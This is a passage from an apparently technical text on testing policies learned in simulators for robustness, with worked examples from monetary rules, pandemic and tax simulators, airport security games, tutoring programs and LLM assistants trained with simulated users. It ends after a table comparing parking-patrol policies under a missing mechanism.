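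To test for structural error, the office has to remove all ten simulators of one theory, train on the other twenty and test on the ten it removed, then repeat this for each theory. Two of the experiments described earlier did something similar on a small scale. Müller and Sabatelli tested their traffic signals in a simulator with a car-following model not used in training, and Zeng and colleagues replaced the language model that simulated the customer.

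The office should group simulators by what they share. Three successive versions of one language model product belong in the same group, because training on two and testing on the third would not reveal errors common to all three. Simulators can also share components. If every theory of drivers uses the same traffic model to convert compliance into bus delays, leaving out one theory does not test the traffic model.

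Testing is harder when theories have different variables, as they often do. The app simulator might record how many warnings drivers sent, while the habit simulator does not. The policy can use only what the real office will observe, such as past compliance and patrol hours, and every simulator has to produce those observations in the same units. The office should also decide in advance what counts as passing. One reasonable standard is that the policy must do no worse than the present patrols under any held-out theory.

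If a policy fails on a theory that the office considers credible, the office should include that theory in the final training. Protecting people matters more than reserving the theory for testing, but the office then needs a new theory if it wants to test again.

### Interest-rate rules in rival economies

In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (2003), Andrew Levin and John Williams tested simple interest-rate rules on three competing models of the economy, which differ in how much people look ahead. In the most forward-looking model, households and firms act on what they expect the central bank to do, while in the most backward-looking one, inflation and output depend on their own past values. Levin and Williams optimised a rule for each model and then ran it in the others. Rules suited to a forward-looking economy could perform very badly in the backward-looking one,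 and even make it unstable.

A much smaller example, not taken from their study, shows how this can happen. Let π be inflation and i the interest rate, both measured as deviations from their normal levels, and suppose that a backward-looking economy follows

π_{t+1} = π_t − 0.1 × (i_t − π_t).

The central bank uses the rule i_t = ρ i_{t−1} + cπ_t, where ρ is the share of last quarter's rate that it carries over. With ρ = 1 and c = 0.5, the bank keeps raising the rate as long as inflation is above normal. The rate is still high when inflation gets back to normal, so it pushes inflation below normal, and each swing is about twice as large as the one before. With ρ = 0.5 and c = 1, inflation's deviation from normal eventually shrinks by about 14 per cent a quarter.

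In a forward-looking economy, a rule with a high ρ can work well. People who expect the interest rate to keep rising cut their spending immediately, so the bank can raise the rate slowly. An analyst who varied only the parameters of the forward-looking model would keep this effect in every version and might never see the instability.

Levin and Williams tested the robustness of rules chosen for a single model by running them in the other models. They also optimised for robustness by searching for rules that did well across all three models, judged by the average or the worst case. A rule that makes any one of the models unstable fails by either standard.

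### A pandemic policy with two wrong numbers

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) extended the AI Economist to the Covid-19 pandemic. In its simulator, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. each choose one of ten levels of restrictions, which they can change at most once every 28 days. The federal government sets a subsidy of up to about $55 per person per day. Restrictions slow the spread of the virus but raise unemployment. Social welfare is a weighted sum of a health index and an economic index.

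Trott and colleagues fitted the simulator to data from 2020 and trained the policies in it by reinforcement learning. At the fitted values, federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher under the learned policies than under the restrictions and subsidies that governments had used, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments also did better.

They then deliberately made the simulator wrong by multiplying the effect of restrictions on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15, and their effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. For each combination, they compared the learned policies with the historical ones, as in a single column of the table. The learned policies still did better in most combinations, and lost their lead only where the changes to the two effects were large.

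Trott and colleagues tested the policies for robustness to these errors but trained them using only the fitted values, which makes the result encouraging. However, part of the advantage may arise because the learned policies respond to infections and unemployment as they develop, while the historical policies follow a fixed record. Real governors would probably have reacted if the virus had spread faster than it did.

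The range for transmission also looks narrow. In early 2021, a period not used to fit it, the simulator explained 54 per cent of the variance in unemployment but only 35 per cent of the variance in deaths. Such a simulator could easily be wrong by more than 15 per cent about how much restrictions slow the virus.

### Taxpayers with a different attitude to risk

A small difference in people's behaviour can cause a large loss for the policy-maker. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-player game. Each cell shows the first player's payoff first.

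| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses top | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| First player chooses bottom | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

A perfectly rational second player always chooses left, so the first player's best reply is top. But the second player loses only 1 point by choosing right, and a first player who has chosen top then loses 50. The first player can avoid that risk by choosing bottom, which gives up 1 point.

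Zhao and colleagues looked for the same problem in the AI Economist's tax simulator, using four taxpayers. The parameter η measures how strongly the taxpayers avoid risk. Its original value is 0.23, and they also tested 0.11, 0.19 and 0.27. Welfare is productivity multiplied by a measure of equality.

| Tax policy | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 527 | 427 | 326 | 162 |
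| US federal rates of 2018 | 637 | 497 | 335 | 150 |
| Saez formula | 597 | 487 | 381 | 189 |
| Learned at 0.11 | 683 | 506 | 253 | 140 |
| Learned at 0.19 | 665 | 543 | 308 | 82 |
| Learned at 0.23 | 628 | 515 | 386 | 123 |
| Learned at 0.27 | 603 | 477 | 339 | 137 |
| Trained for robustness | 646 | 514 | 375 | 164 |

The Saez formula estimates the best tax rates from economic theory. Zhao and colleagues group it with the static baselines, although it updates its estimates over time.

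In the first three columns, the policy trained at the tested value of η scores highest, as expected. The learned policies can do much worse at other values of η. The policy trained at η = 0.19 scores 543 at that value but only 82 at η = 0.27, where having no taxes scores 162. In the last column, all three simple baselines score higher than all four ordinary learned policies.

The diagonal entry in the last column is only 137. A policy trained at η = 0.27 did worse at 0.27 than no taxes at all, so the learning algorithm failed to find a good policy for these taxpayers. The simple taxes did better partly because of this poor training, so the column is weaker evidence than it first appears that learned policies are fragile. Even so, the federal rates also beat the policy from the original setting by 637 to 628 at η = 0.11, where the learning algorithm had worked well.

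The test also varied how randomly the taxpayers behave, by raising a bonus for random behaviour in their learning algorithm from 0.025 to 0.25 or 2.5. The policy trained with the most random taxpayers scored 135 with them, the best result in that setting, but only 104 with the original taxpayers. The policy trained with the original taxpayers scored 386 with them and still scored 129 with the most random ones.

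The policy in the last row came from adversarial training, which the section on worst-case optimisation explains. It guards against a set of behaviours in which simulated taxpayers may act against their own interests to reduce welfare, but only within a limit on how much they could gain by behaving differently. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a set can include the behaviour of people with slightly different goals and people who maximise imperfectly. Unlike the other learned policies, this one was trained for robustness as well as tested for it.

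Dividing each score by the best score in the same setting makes policies comparable across settings. Over all six settings, the policy trained with the original taxpayers falls as low as 65 per cent of the best. Adversarial training keeps the robust policy at or above 87 per cent, which matches the Saez formula from economic theory. The robust policy and the formula also have nearly equal averages, at about 95 per cent.

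Two choices in the evaluation probably make the results look better than an office should expect. Zhao and colleagues trained nine models for each method and dropped the six worst evaluation runs, so the scores show what training can achieve when it goes well. For the robust method, they also used taxpayers with η = 0.27 to select the nine models from fifteen candidates and to set the degree of caution. The last column also uses η = 0.27, so it is not a held-out test of the robust policy. They state that the robust policy is within a standard error of the best for every type of taxpayer, but in that column it scored 164 ± 9 and the Saez formula scored 189 ± 1.

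The same study's second experiment used a randomly generated four-player game. A policy trained with ordinary opponents scored 104 against them and −232 against opponents strongly hostile to it. A robust policy scored 221 against ordinary opponents and −53 against hostile ones. Its higher score against ordinary opponents again suggests that ordinary training had not found the best policy, so part of the benefit of adversarial training here may be better learning in general.

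### Kinds of change that training left out

Zhao and colleagues changed what the taxpayers wanted and how randomly they acted, but left changes in how the economy works to future research. *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a more complicated economy. Its simulator is an agent-based model, which computes the behaviour of the whole economy from the actions of individual households, firms, a central bank and a government.

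Agrawal and colleagues first trained policies by ordinary reinforcement learning and then changed the model. Small changes made the policies noticeably less effective. The researchers then tried several kinds of adversarial training, which produced policies that were resilient both to the kinds of change included in training and to other kinds.

The result for unfamiliar changes is more valuable, because a real economy will rarely differ from a simulator in exactly the way covered in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues found something similar for the simulated hopper, whose policy worked across a range of body weights not used in training.

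A policy's success on a changed simulator is stronger evidence of robustness when the change differs more from those used in training. Suppose that training makes households spend less and the test makes firms invest less. Both changes reduce total demand, so a policy that handles one may handle the other for the same reason, even though they affect different parts of the model. A test in which households stop trusting the currency would be more demanding. A study can show that a test is hard by reporting how much an ordinary policy loses in it. If the ordinary policy loses almost nothing, the robust policy's success is not informative.

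### Searching for the policy that a simulator misjudges most

A cross-simulator table covers only the policies that somebody has trained, and the simulator's worst mistake may concern a different one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, search for that policy directly. They judge a simulator M by its largest error about the value of any policy,

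max_π |J_real(π) − J_M(π)|.

Searching for this maximum directly would take a lot of computation, so they turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The states, actions and real system's transitions stay the same, but the reward at each step is now the simulator's prediction error. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If the simulator predicts that compliance will fall from 90 to 89 per cent but it falls to 80, the error is 9 points.

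The original parking simulator makes this error only in months without patrols, so a program that maximises the error would stop the patrols and gain 9 points of error a month until compliance reached its minimum. It would then run a burst of patrols to raise compliance, and stop them again. The unconstrained optimiser chose much the same pattern because it looked profitable, but this search finds it even though its objective does not include money.

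Dann and colleagues prove that

max_π |J_real(π) − J_M(π)| ≤ γ × L × E*,

where E* is the largest discounted total of errors that any policy can collect. L is a limit on how much the simulated value can change per unit of change in the state, for example in euros per percentage point of compliance. If even the best error-seeking policy finds little error, the simulator's values are accurate for all policies.

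A large error total does not always mean a large difference in value, because the formula is an upper bound. The errors a policy collects may cancel out or have no effect on its score. Dann and colleagues describe a system with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene badly but values every policy correctly. If the error measure included the screen, the search could find that error and miss a smaller one that affects a policy's value. The office should therefore calculate the difference in value for any policy the search finds.

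The method also repairs the simulator. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current error-seeking policy in the real system and record what happens.
2. Train a critic, a network that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones.
3. Adjust the simulator so that the critic finds them harder to tell apart.
4. Train the policy to go where the critic still finds large errors.

In one set of experiments, the training data for five simulated machines contained too few examples of difficult situations, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. In those situations, the prediction error of an ordinary simulator was 1.55 to 2.20 times that of the new method. The new method also reduced average error over all situations on four machines. On the fifth, a pendulum, it raised average error from 0.055 to 0.076 while reducing error in difficult situations from 0.178 to 0.081. This comparison favours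 the new method, because the ordinary simulator learned only from the initial data while the new method could collect more.

In a second experiment, both methods had a million steps in the real environment. The ordinary method used them to maximise the task's reward and fitted its simulator to the resulting data. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator, with no penalty for uncertainty. Across five runs, the policies trained in the new method's simulator came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary simulator failed on three. This is better evidence because both methods had the same amount of data, but they also fitted their simulators differently, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from looking for errors.

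Giving hard examples too much extra weight can reduce the benefit. On the simulated hopper, the error in difficult situations was 0.077 when the method limited the extra weight to a factor of 3. With a limit of 10, the error was 0.119 and varied more between runs, though it was still below the ordinary simulator's 0.140.

All these results come from control tasks such as balancing a pole, in which the "real" system is itself a physics simulation and no people take part. A million steps can be run quickly there, but would take about 83,000 years in an office that makes one decision a month. The search also needs to try actions in the real system where the simulator is unreliable, so a city would have to experiment on its residents with policies whose effects it cannot predict.

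An office can still use the search by substituting a held-out simulator for the city. It would look for the policy whose scores differ most between the slow-decay simulator and the warning-app simulator, then check whether that policy resembles anything it might adopt. If so, the office should first investigate the assumption that causes the difference. Like a disagreement penalty, the search does not reveal errors that both simulators share.

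### The modeller chooses the test

In all of these tests, researchers choose how the test simulator differs from the training simulator. Trott and colleagues changed two coefficients, but in every version of their simulator the virus never crosses a state border and people never tire of restrictions. They list both assumptions as simplifications. Using a finer grid of the same two coefficients would not test either assumption.

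To avoid choosing held-out simulators that favour its policy, an office can have a separate team build them without seeing the policy, and give the team credit for finding a plausible world in which the policy fails. The office can also use its past forecast errors to decide how much the held-out simulators should differ from the training simulators. If its earlier forecasts of compliance were typically wrong by 30 per cent, a test that shifts compliance by only 15 per cent is too easy.

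Independent testers help only with possibilities that at least one team has considered. If neither team considers that drivers might respond to heavier patrols by fitting false number plates, the scores will not reflect that possibility.

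## Trials with real people

A policy can perform well on every held-out simulator and still fail with real people. Few researchers have tested policies on real people, because a trial needs participants who respond to the policy and a result that can be measured soon afterwards. Security patrols, tutoring programs and chat assistants meet both conditions, and the patrol studies compare caution with better modelling most thoroughly.

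### Guarding eight doors

In a security game, a defender places a few guards at random among many targets, and an attacker who knows the probabilities chooses one target. The policy is the set of coverage probabilities, written x_t for target t. An attacker who gets R_t from an unguarded target and P_t, a negative number, from a guarded one can expect

U_t = x_t P_t + (1 − x_t) R_t.

The defender's expected score has the same form with different payoffs. The defender knows all the payoffs, so the uncertainty is about how a human attacker will choose.

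Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff with a program of this type in August 2007. The program assumes a perfectly rational attacker, who always chooses the target with the highest U_t and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The optimal schedule for this nominal simulator can be fragile, because another target may be almost as attractive to the attacker but far more damaging for the defender to lose.

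Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had 218 people play 2,960 games to compare that schedule with more cautious ones. Engineering students tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while three guards protected the doors. They started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents a point. Before choosing, they watched the guards for 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or read the exact probabilities on the screen.

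The robust method, COBRA, considers all the doors within 2.5 points of the attacker's best choice, usually three or four of the eight, and takes the worst case among them. It also allows for anchoring, the tendency of people who have seen little of the guards to assume that all arrangements are equally likely. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the anchoring is. The table shows the defender's results for one set of payoffs when students knew the exact probabilities.

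| Schedule | Score the defender planned for | Students whose choice gave at least that score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational attacker | 0.39 | 12.5% | −2.19 |
| COBRA, α = 0.37 | −0.30 | 95% | −0.33 |
| Worst case over all doors | −1.63 | 100% | between −1.63 and −1 |

The schedule for a rational attacker did worse than the minimum that pure worst-case planning guaranteed. Pure worst-case planning was safe but spread the guards over doors that few people would choose. COBRA left one door where the defender could expect −5, but its average of −0.33 is possible only if none of the 40 students chose that door. A moderate uncertainty set therefore did better than either extreme.

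Part of COBRA's advantage came from modelling people's perception. With α set to zero, which removes anchoring and leaves only the caution, COBRA still beat the rational schedule in two of the four payoff structures when students had watched 20 rounds or knew the probabilities. The version with anchoring did even better. This surprised Pita and colleagues, who had expected anchoring to matter little for students who knew the exact probabilities.

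Caution did not always help. In a third payoff structure, the rational schedule beat all the others when students knew the probabilities. An attacker's mistakes hurt the defender less there, so there was less to protect against. In the fourth structure, the attacker's gain was always the defender's loss. Any mistake by the attacker then helps the defender, and COBRA without anchoring produces the same schedule as the rational model. Pita and colleagues chose the other three structures so that small mistakes by the attacker would hurt the defender, so the experiment probably overstates how often caution helps.

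### Limiting the damage from each mistake

COBRA has a sharp boundary. It fully protects a door 2.4 points below the attacker's best and ignores one 2.6 points below. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the boundary with a sliding limit in a method called MATCH:

defender's loss ≤ β × attacker's loss.

Both losses are measured from the outcome of the attacker's best choice. Suppose that choice is worth 2 points to the attacker and −0.5 to the defender. An attacker who chooses a door worth 1.5 gives up half a point, so with β = 1 the defender's score at that door must be at least −1. An attacker who chooses a door worth −1 gives up 3 points, so the defender's score there may fall to −3.5. MATCH gives the same guarantee as worst-case planning over all doors when β = 0, and it produces the schedule for a rational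 attacker when β is very large.

The rival schedule was based on quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of attacking target t is proportional to exp(λU_t), where U_t is the attacker's expected value from that target. At λ = 0.75, the value used in most of the games, one extra point of expected value makes a target about 2.1 times as likely to be attacked. The defender chooses the schedule with the best average score against this behaviour.

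In total, 363 people recruited online played 8,823 games. Of 100 new payoff structures, MATCH did significantly better on 42 and significantly worse on 6, with no clear difference on 52. "Significantly" here means chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5 per cent of the time. Pita and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, without tuning it.

MATCH's caution helped where the behavioural model was wrong, which partly explains the result. In 83 of the 100 structures, people's choices differed significantly from the quantal-response prediction, and MATCH won 40 of these and lost 3. In the other 17, where the prediction was roughly right, it won 2 and lost 3, so caution brought no visible benefit.

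Pita and colleagues refitted the model by estimating a separate λ for each of 15 structures in which MATCH had won, then ran new games. MATCH won 8 and the other 7 showed no clear difference. The comparison favours MATCH because all 15 structures came from its earlier wins. But the refitted model's predictions still failed the test of fit in all 15, which points to structural error in the model and not just a badly chosen λ.

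### A better model of the attacker

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, changed the equation. They kept the random element of quantal response but replaced expected value with a simpler sum:

Û_t = −9.85x_t + 0.37R_t + 0.15P_t.

Expected value multiplies probabilities by payoffs, whereas this formula adds them, possibly because people use a rule of thumb instead of calculating expected values. Raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points always makes it less attractive by the same amount, equivalent to cutting its reward by about 2.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the three weights from the choices of only 33 people in ten games. In their version of the test of fit, the new model's predictions passed for 51 of 100 other payoff structures, compared with 8 for the older model.

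They then compared the schedule based on this model with MATCH, in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. They also tested versions of MATCH with the new formula for the attacker's losses, a tuned β, or both. To tune β, they tried 100 values between 0 and 5 and kept the one that scored best against simulated attackers who followed the new model. Each row of the table covers 22 payoff structures, and only significant differences count as wins.

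| Attackers | Cautious schedule | New model wins | No clear difference | Cautious schedule wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with new formula | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with tuned β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Security experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
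| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 13–1 result reversed the earlier verdict, which had favoured caution. But most of the lead disappeared once MATCH, the cautious method, had the new formula and a tuned β. The resulting score of 5 to 3 is weak evidence, since eight coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 73 per cent of the time. MATCH with the new formula also beat the original MATCH in 11 structures and lost in 3, so better modelling and caution can be combined. A cautious method needs some idea of which mistakes people are likely to make, and MATCH worked better when that idea was more accurate.

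The model's lead also shrank when the attackers or the task changed. The security experts were serving or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, and their choices were somewhat closer to perfect rationality than the online workers'. Against the experts, the model with its old weights won 6 to 3, but its average score was higher than MATCH's in only 11 of the 22 structures. Each average came from 27 experts, compared with at least 45 online workers, which made it harder for differences to reach significance. In the game with 24 targets, the model led 8 to 3 with the old weights and 11 to 1 after Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated them from 388 choices in that game.

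These results suggest that the transport office would gain more by first collecting data about drivers' choices than by enlarging the uncertainty set. Caution is more useful when the office has to apply its model to new drivers or a new kind of patrol before it can refit the weights. Even against the experts, the schedule based on the new model scored higher in all 22 structures than the one that assumes perfect rationality, and the difference was significant in 19 of them.

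The scores are less useful for estimating how often each method would win in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues selected payoff structures for which the competing methods produced clearly different schedules. Milind Tambe and Sarit Kraus co-wrote all three patrol studies, so the evidence comes largely from one research group, although that group overturned its own earlier conclusion.

### Predicting which lessons will work

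A tutoring program chooses which exercise a pupil does next, and its simulator is a model of how pupils learn. A simple model assumes that a pupil has either learned a skill or not. It contains the probability that an exercise will teach the skill, and the probability that a pupil will answer correctly with or without the skill. An optimiser can then search for the order of exercises that gives the highest simulated test score.

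Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed running each teaching policy in several student models as well as the one used to design it. This produces the table of policies and simulators described in the previous section. Under a strict rule, a new policy must beat the old one in every model before anyone tries it on pupils.

One of the two case studies concerns a program that teaches fractions. A single student model had predicted that an adaptive policy would teach more than the standard sequence, but an experiment with pupils found no significant difference. The matrix showed that this policy might not help real students. The other case study used an earlier concept-learning task, in which people use examples to work out a hidden rule, such as which numbers belong to a category. The matrix indicated that a new policy could improve learning on this task.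 In the original experiments, planned examples generally worked better than random ones, although no policy beat the alternatives on every task.

Both case studies applied the matrix to experiments whose results were already known. The same researchers later used it in advance to choose a simple policy for the fractions program. Several student models predicted an improvement, but the new experiment again found no significant difference. Looking for reasons, the researchers found that the pupils differed from those in the data used to train the models, and that the problems came in a very different order. Because all the models were trained on the same kind of past data, they could all make the same wrong prediction. The matrix is therefore more useful for detecting that a policy depends on one model than for showing that a policy will work.

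*Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used importance sampling, a check that doesn't require a student model. It estimates a new policy's score from past pupils' results, giving more weight to pupils whose sequence of exercises the new policy would have been likely to choose. Suppose an old program chose between two exercises by coin toss, and a new one always gives A and then B. A quarter of past pupils received that sequence, so each of them counts four times and the others are ignored. The method becomes unreliable for long sequences, because after ten such choices only about one pupil in 1,000 has a matching record.

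Mandel and colleagues used this check to select policies for a fractions game, then tried the best ones with 2,000 students. The adaptive policy raised their measure of achievement in the game by 32 per cent and did significantly better than both random choice and an expert-designed sequence. The measure was based on the number of levels completed, so the gain does not show that students learned 32 per cent more about fractions.

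By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments with teaching sequences optimised from data. In 21 of them, at least one optimised policy was significantly better than every alternative tested. Four found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and one found that the optimised policy did worse. Experiments that find no benefit are less likely to be published, so the true success rate may be lower.

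The results depended heavily on what the program taught. Optimised policies performed better in 11 of 14 experiments on separate facts, such as foreign vocabulary, where psychologists have good models of how people learn and forget. They did not clearly perform better in any experiment on how to order connected topics such as fractions. Of 15 classroom experiments, three showed a significant advantage for optimised policies and four more showed one only for weaker students.

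Many of the successful policies were also tested only against weak alternatives. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for at least some students, 17 compared the new policy only with random sequences or other optimised policies that had no record of success. Of the remaining 17 experiments, only 6 used such weak alternatives. Several successful teams had checked their policies under more than one model before the trial, while several unsuccessful ones had relied on a single model that overestimated the benefit. This pattern supports testing across models, but the experiments also differed in subject, students and comparison policies, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

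### Assistants trained with simulated users

The same question about realism applies to chat assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user. One kind of simulator was a model told to play a user with a given goal. The other was the same model after further training on messages people had written to chatbots, taken from the WildChat collection. Other language models scored each simulated conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant learned to raise its score.

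In the study, 283 real users compared the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 50.6 per cent of the time against the original, untrained assistant, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the rise in its reward during training did not carry over to people. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human messages won 58.1 per cent of the time against the original and 57.3 per cent against the role-play-trained assistant, each with a margin of 3.8 points.

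Assistants trained with role-playing simulators had done better in an automated test. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests that language models judge with checklists, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator beat the original 55.4 per cent of the time. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's first message raised this to 59.9 per cent, and a version with randomly chosen personalities reached 61.3 per cent. The assistant trained with the simulator that had learned from human messages won 68.4 per cent of the time. That simulator may have had an advantage because its training data and WildBench both come from WildChat, so the trial with participants is more independent evidence.

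Newer and larger role-playing models did not make role-playing a good substitute for human data. With the original 14-billion-parameter role-playing model, the assistant's win rate on WildBench was 61.3 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent with a newer model of the same size and 63.3 per cent with a newer 32-billion-parameter model. With simulators trained on human messages, the win rate was 68.4 per cent at 14 billion simulator parameters and 75.0 per cent at 32 billion.

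The study also supports testing on held-out simulators. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse when tested with the simulator based on human messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with role-playing users. A developer could have found this weakness before recruiting anyone. But Suh and colleagues trained each assistant with only one simulator, so the trial cannot show whether training with an ensemble would have made the role-play-trained assistant more robust.

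### Rare harms, slow changes and whole cities

None of these trials trained one policy on an ensemble and another on a single simulator, then compared the two on people. The patrol studies come closest, but their uncertainty sets contain the possible choices of one attacker in a single round. They don't test robust planning over many months, where an early mistake changes the situation later on.

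The trials are also too small to measure the rare disasters that worst-case planning is meant to prevent. If none of 283 participants behaves harmfully, the true share who would do so could still be about 1 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit), or 1,000 people in a city of 100,000.

Paid volunteers in a game may also take risks that real offenders would avoid. A student caught behind a door lost at most $1.50, while a real offender could lose a driving licence or a job. Recruiting security experts made the attackers more knowledgeable but did not change these stakes. Each patrol game also ended after a single attack. In the real city, drivers would have months to notice a new schedule, change their habits and teach others to do the same, the kind of adjustment the Lucas critique describes.

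A trial that assigns people to policies individually usually assumes that one person's policy does not affect another's result. That is reasonable for someone playing alone against computer guards, but not for drivers who share streets and warn each other. To measure the whole effect of a patrol policy, researchers would have to randomly assign entire cities, and each city would count as one observation. If compliance varies between cities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a simple comparison of ten cities under each policy has a standard error of about 4.5 points. An improvement of less than about 9 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, even if each city had many drivers.

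## What happens when the uncertainty set is wrong

A trial with a few hundred people rarely shows whether an uncertainty set contains the real society. An office usually finds out that its set is wrong later, when results fall below the worst case it computed. A misspecified set leaves out the real society or has the wrong centre, shape or size. It can still offer some protection, but only if one of its models is close to the real society.

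### Four faults and their signs

A set that is too small includes the right kind of behaviour but too narrow a range of it. For example, a health department might plan a lockdown with simulators in which people cut their contacts by 40 to 50 per cent, when the real cut varies between 25 and 60 per cent from week to week. The department can recognise this problem when results fall above and below the simulated range too often. If the range should contain 95 per cent of weekly results, about one result in 24 weeks should fall outside it. Five or more would do so by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, provided that one week's miss does not make the next more likely.

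An uncertainty set that is too large makes the policy too cautious. If the designers of a tutoring program include simulated pupils who forget everything overnight, the worst-case policy gains little by moving past the first lesson. One sign of an oversized set is a worst-case simulator that nobody finds plausible. Another is that results exceed the computed minimum by a wide margin year after year, although this can also happen because a rare disaster has not yet occurred. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, called the solutions from existing sets "impractically conservative" and proposed the RSVF algorithm described earlier as a remedy.

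An uncertainty set can also have a biased centre, and widening the margins equally does not correct this. Suppose a school district's simulator predicts that 70 per cent of pupils will pass under lesson plan X and 62 per cent under plan Y. The simulated pupils learn too easily from X, and the true shares are 55 and 62 per cent. With a margin of 5 points either way, the worst cases are 65 for X and 57 for Y, so the district picks X. If it widens both margins to 20 points, the worst cases fall to 50 and 42, and it still picks X. It has to lower the centre for X to change the choice. Errors that are mostly in the same direction suggest a biased centre. If errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, those at ten or more of twelve schools would have the same sign only about 4 per cent of the time.

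*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) puts a fitted statistical model at the centre of the uncertainty set, and its experiments confirm that a poorly chosen model worsens the results. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) learns a correction that moves the centre. It compares this correction with keeping the original centre and with refitting the model, for four kinds of artificial misspecification and for power outages. It also tests the correction with a radius of zero, which helps separate the benefit of a better centre from that of caution.

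The hardest fault to notice is a mechanism that every simulator in the ensemble omits. A finance ministry may vary how much simulated taxpayers cut their working hours when rates rise, but never give them the option of moving income into a company. All its simulators then overstate the revenue from a higher top rate. They may also agree closely, because errors that all the simulators share do not add to the spread. Errors that correlate with a variable missing from every simulator, such as the share of self-employed people in a region, are a sign of this fault.

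Widening the existing ranges can hide an omitted mechanism. A very large cut in working hours would reproduce the lost revenue, but the ministry would expect people to work less and would overlook the gain from closing the loophole. Bocconi University's *When Models Are Wrong* describes a similar problem for a carbon tax, where a government relies on climate scenarios from several scientific communities whose models may lack important variables.

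### The guarantee that survives

If the real system lies outside the set but close to one member, the worst-case score still implies a lower bound on the real score. Let M be a simulator in the set whose next-state probabilities, for every state and action, differ from the real ones by at most d in total absolute value. Rewards lie between 0 and R, so no policy can be worth more than R/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor.

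A total difference of d means that reality moves at most d/2 of probability from better outcomes to worse ones. The most that this can cost, per unit of probability, is the difference between the best possible future and the worst, R/(1−γ). One step's error therefore costs at most γ × (d/2) × R/(1−γ), with the factor γ because the next state comes one step later. The error can recur at every step, and the discounted number of steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, is 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the two gives

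J_real(π) ≥ J_M(π) − γdR / [2(1−γ)²].

Since J_M(π) is at least the worst score in the set, the real score is at least that worst score minus the same amount. The bound holds for every policy, including one an optimiser has selected. In an ensemble, a single member has to be close to reality in every state. In a rectangular set, the nearest probabilities for different states and actions may come from different simulators, because the set contains every combination of the simulators' probabilities.

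With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the highest possible score is 20. At d = 0.02, the real score can be up to 3.8 below the worst case. At d = 0.1, it can be up to 19 below, so the bound is almost uninformative. The transport office uses γ = 0.99, which raises the highest possible score to 100, and even d = 0.02 then allows a gap of 99.

Losses of this size can occur. For example, a simulator might predict a reward of 1 every month for ever, worth 20 at γ = 0.95, when in the real city there is a 1 per cent chance each month that a court abolishes the fines for good, after which the reward is 0. The distance d is then 0.02 and the real value is 16.8, so the loss is 3.2, compared with the bound's 3.8. If the monthly chance is 5 per cent, d is 0.1 and the real value is 10.3. The loss is then 9.7, which is about half the bound but still almost half the predicted value.

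The possible loss is smaller if the policy rarely reaches the situations that the simulator gets wrong. If those situations make up a tenth of the policy's discounted time in the real city, the limit at d = 0.02 falls from 3.8 to 0.38.

### When the cautious choice is the worst one

The bound limits how far a policy can fall below its computed worst case, but it doesn't show whether another policy would have been better. The transport office's three policies show how badly the choice can go. The real city has an app that tells drivers where each patrol is, and none of the four simulators includes it. Drivers can use the app to dodge the few patrols under policies B and C, but a burst covers every bus lane at once, so the app is little help.

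| Policy | Lowest simulated score | Average simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, occasional bursts | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| B, light patrols all year | 4 | 6.5 | 3 |
| C, present patrols | 5 | 5 | 2 |

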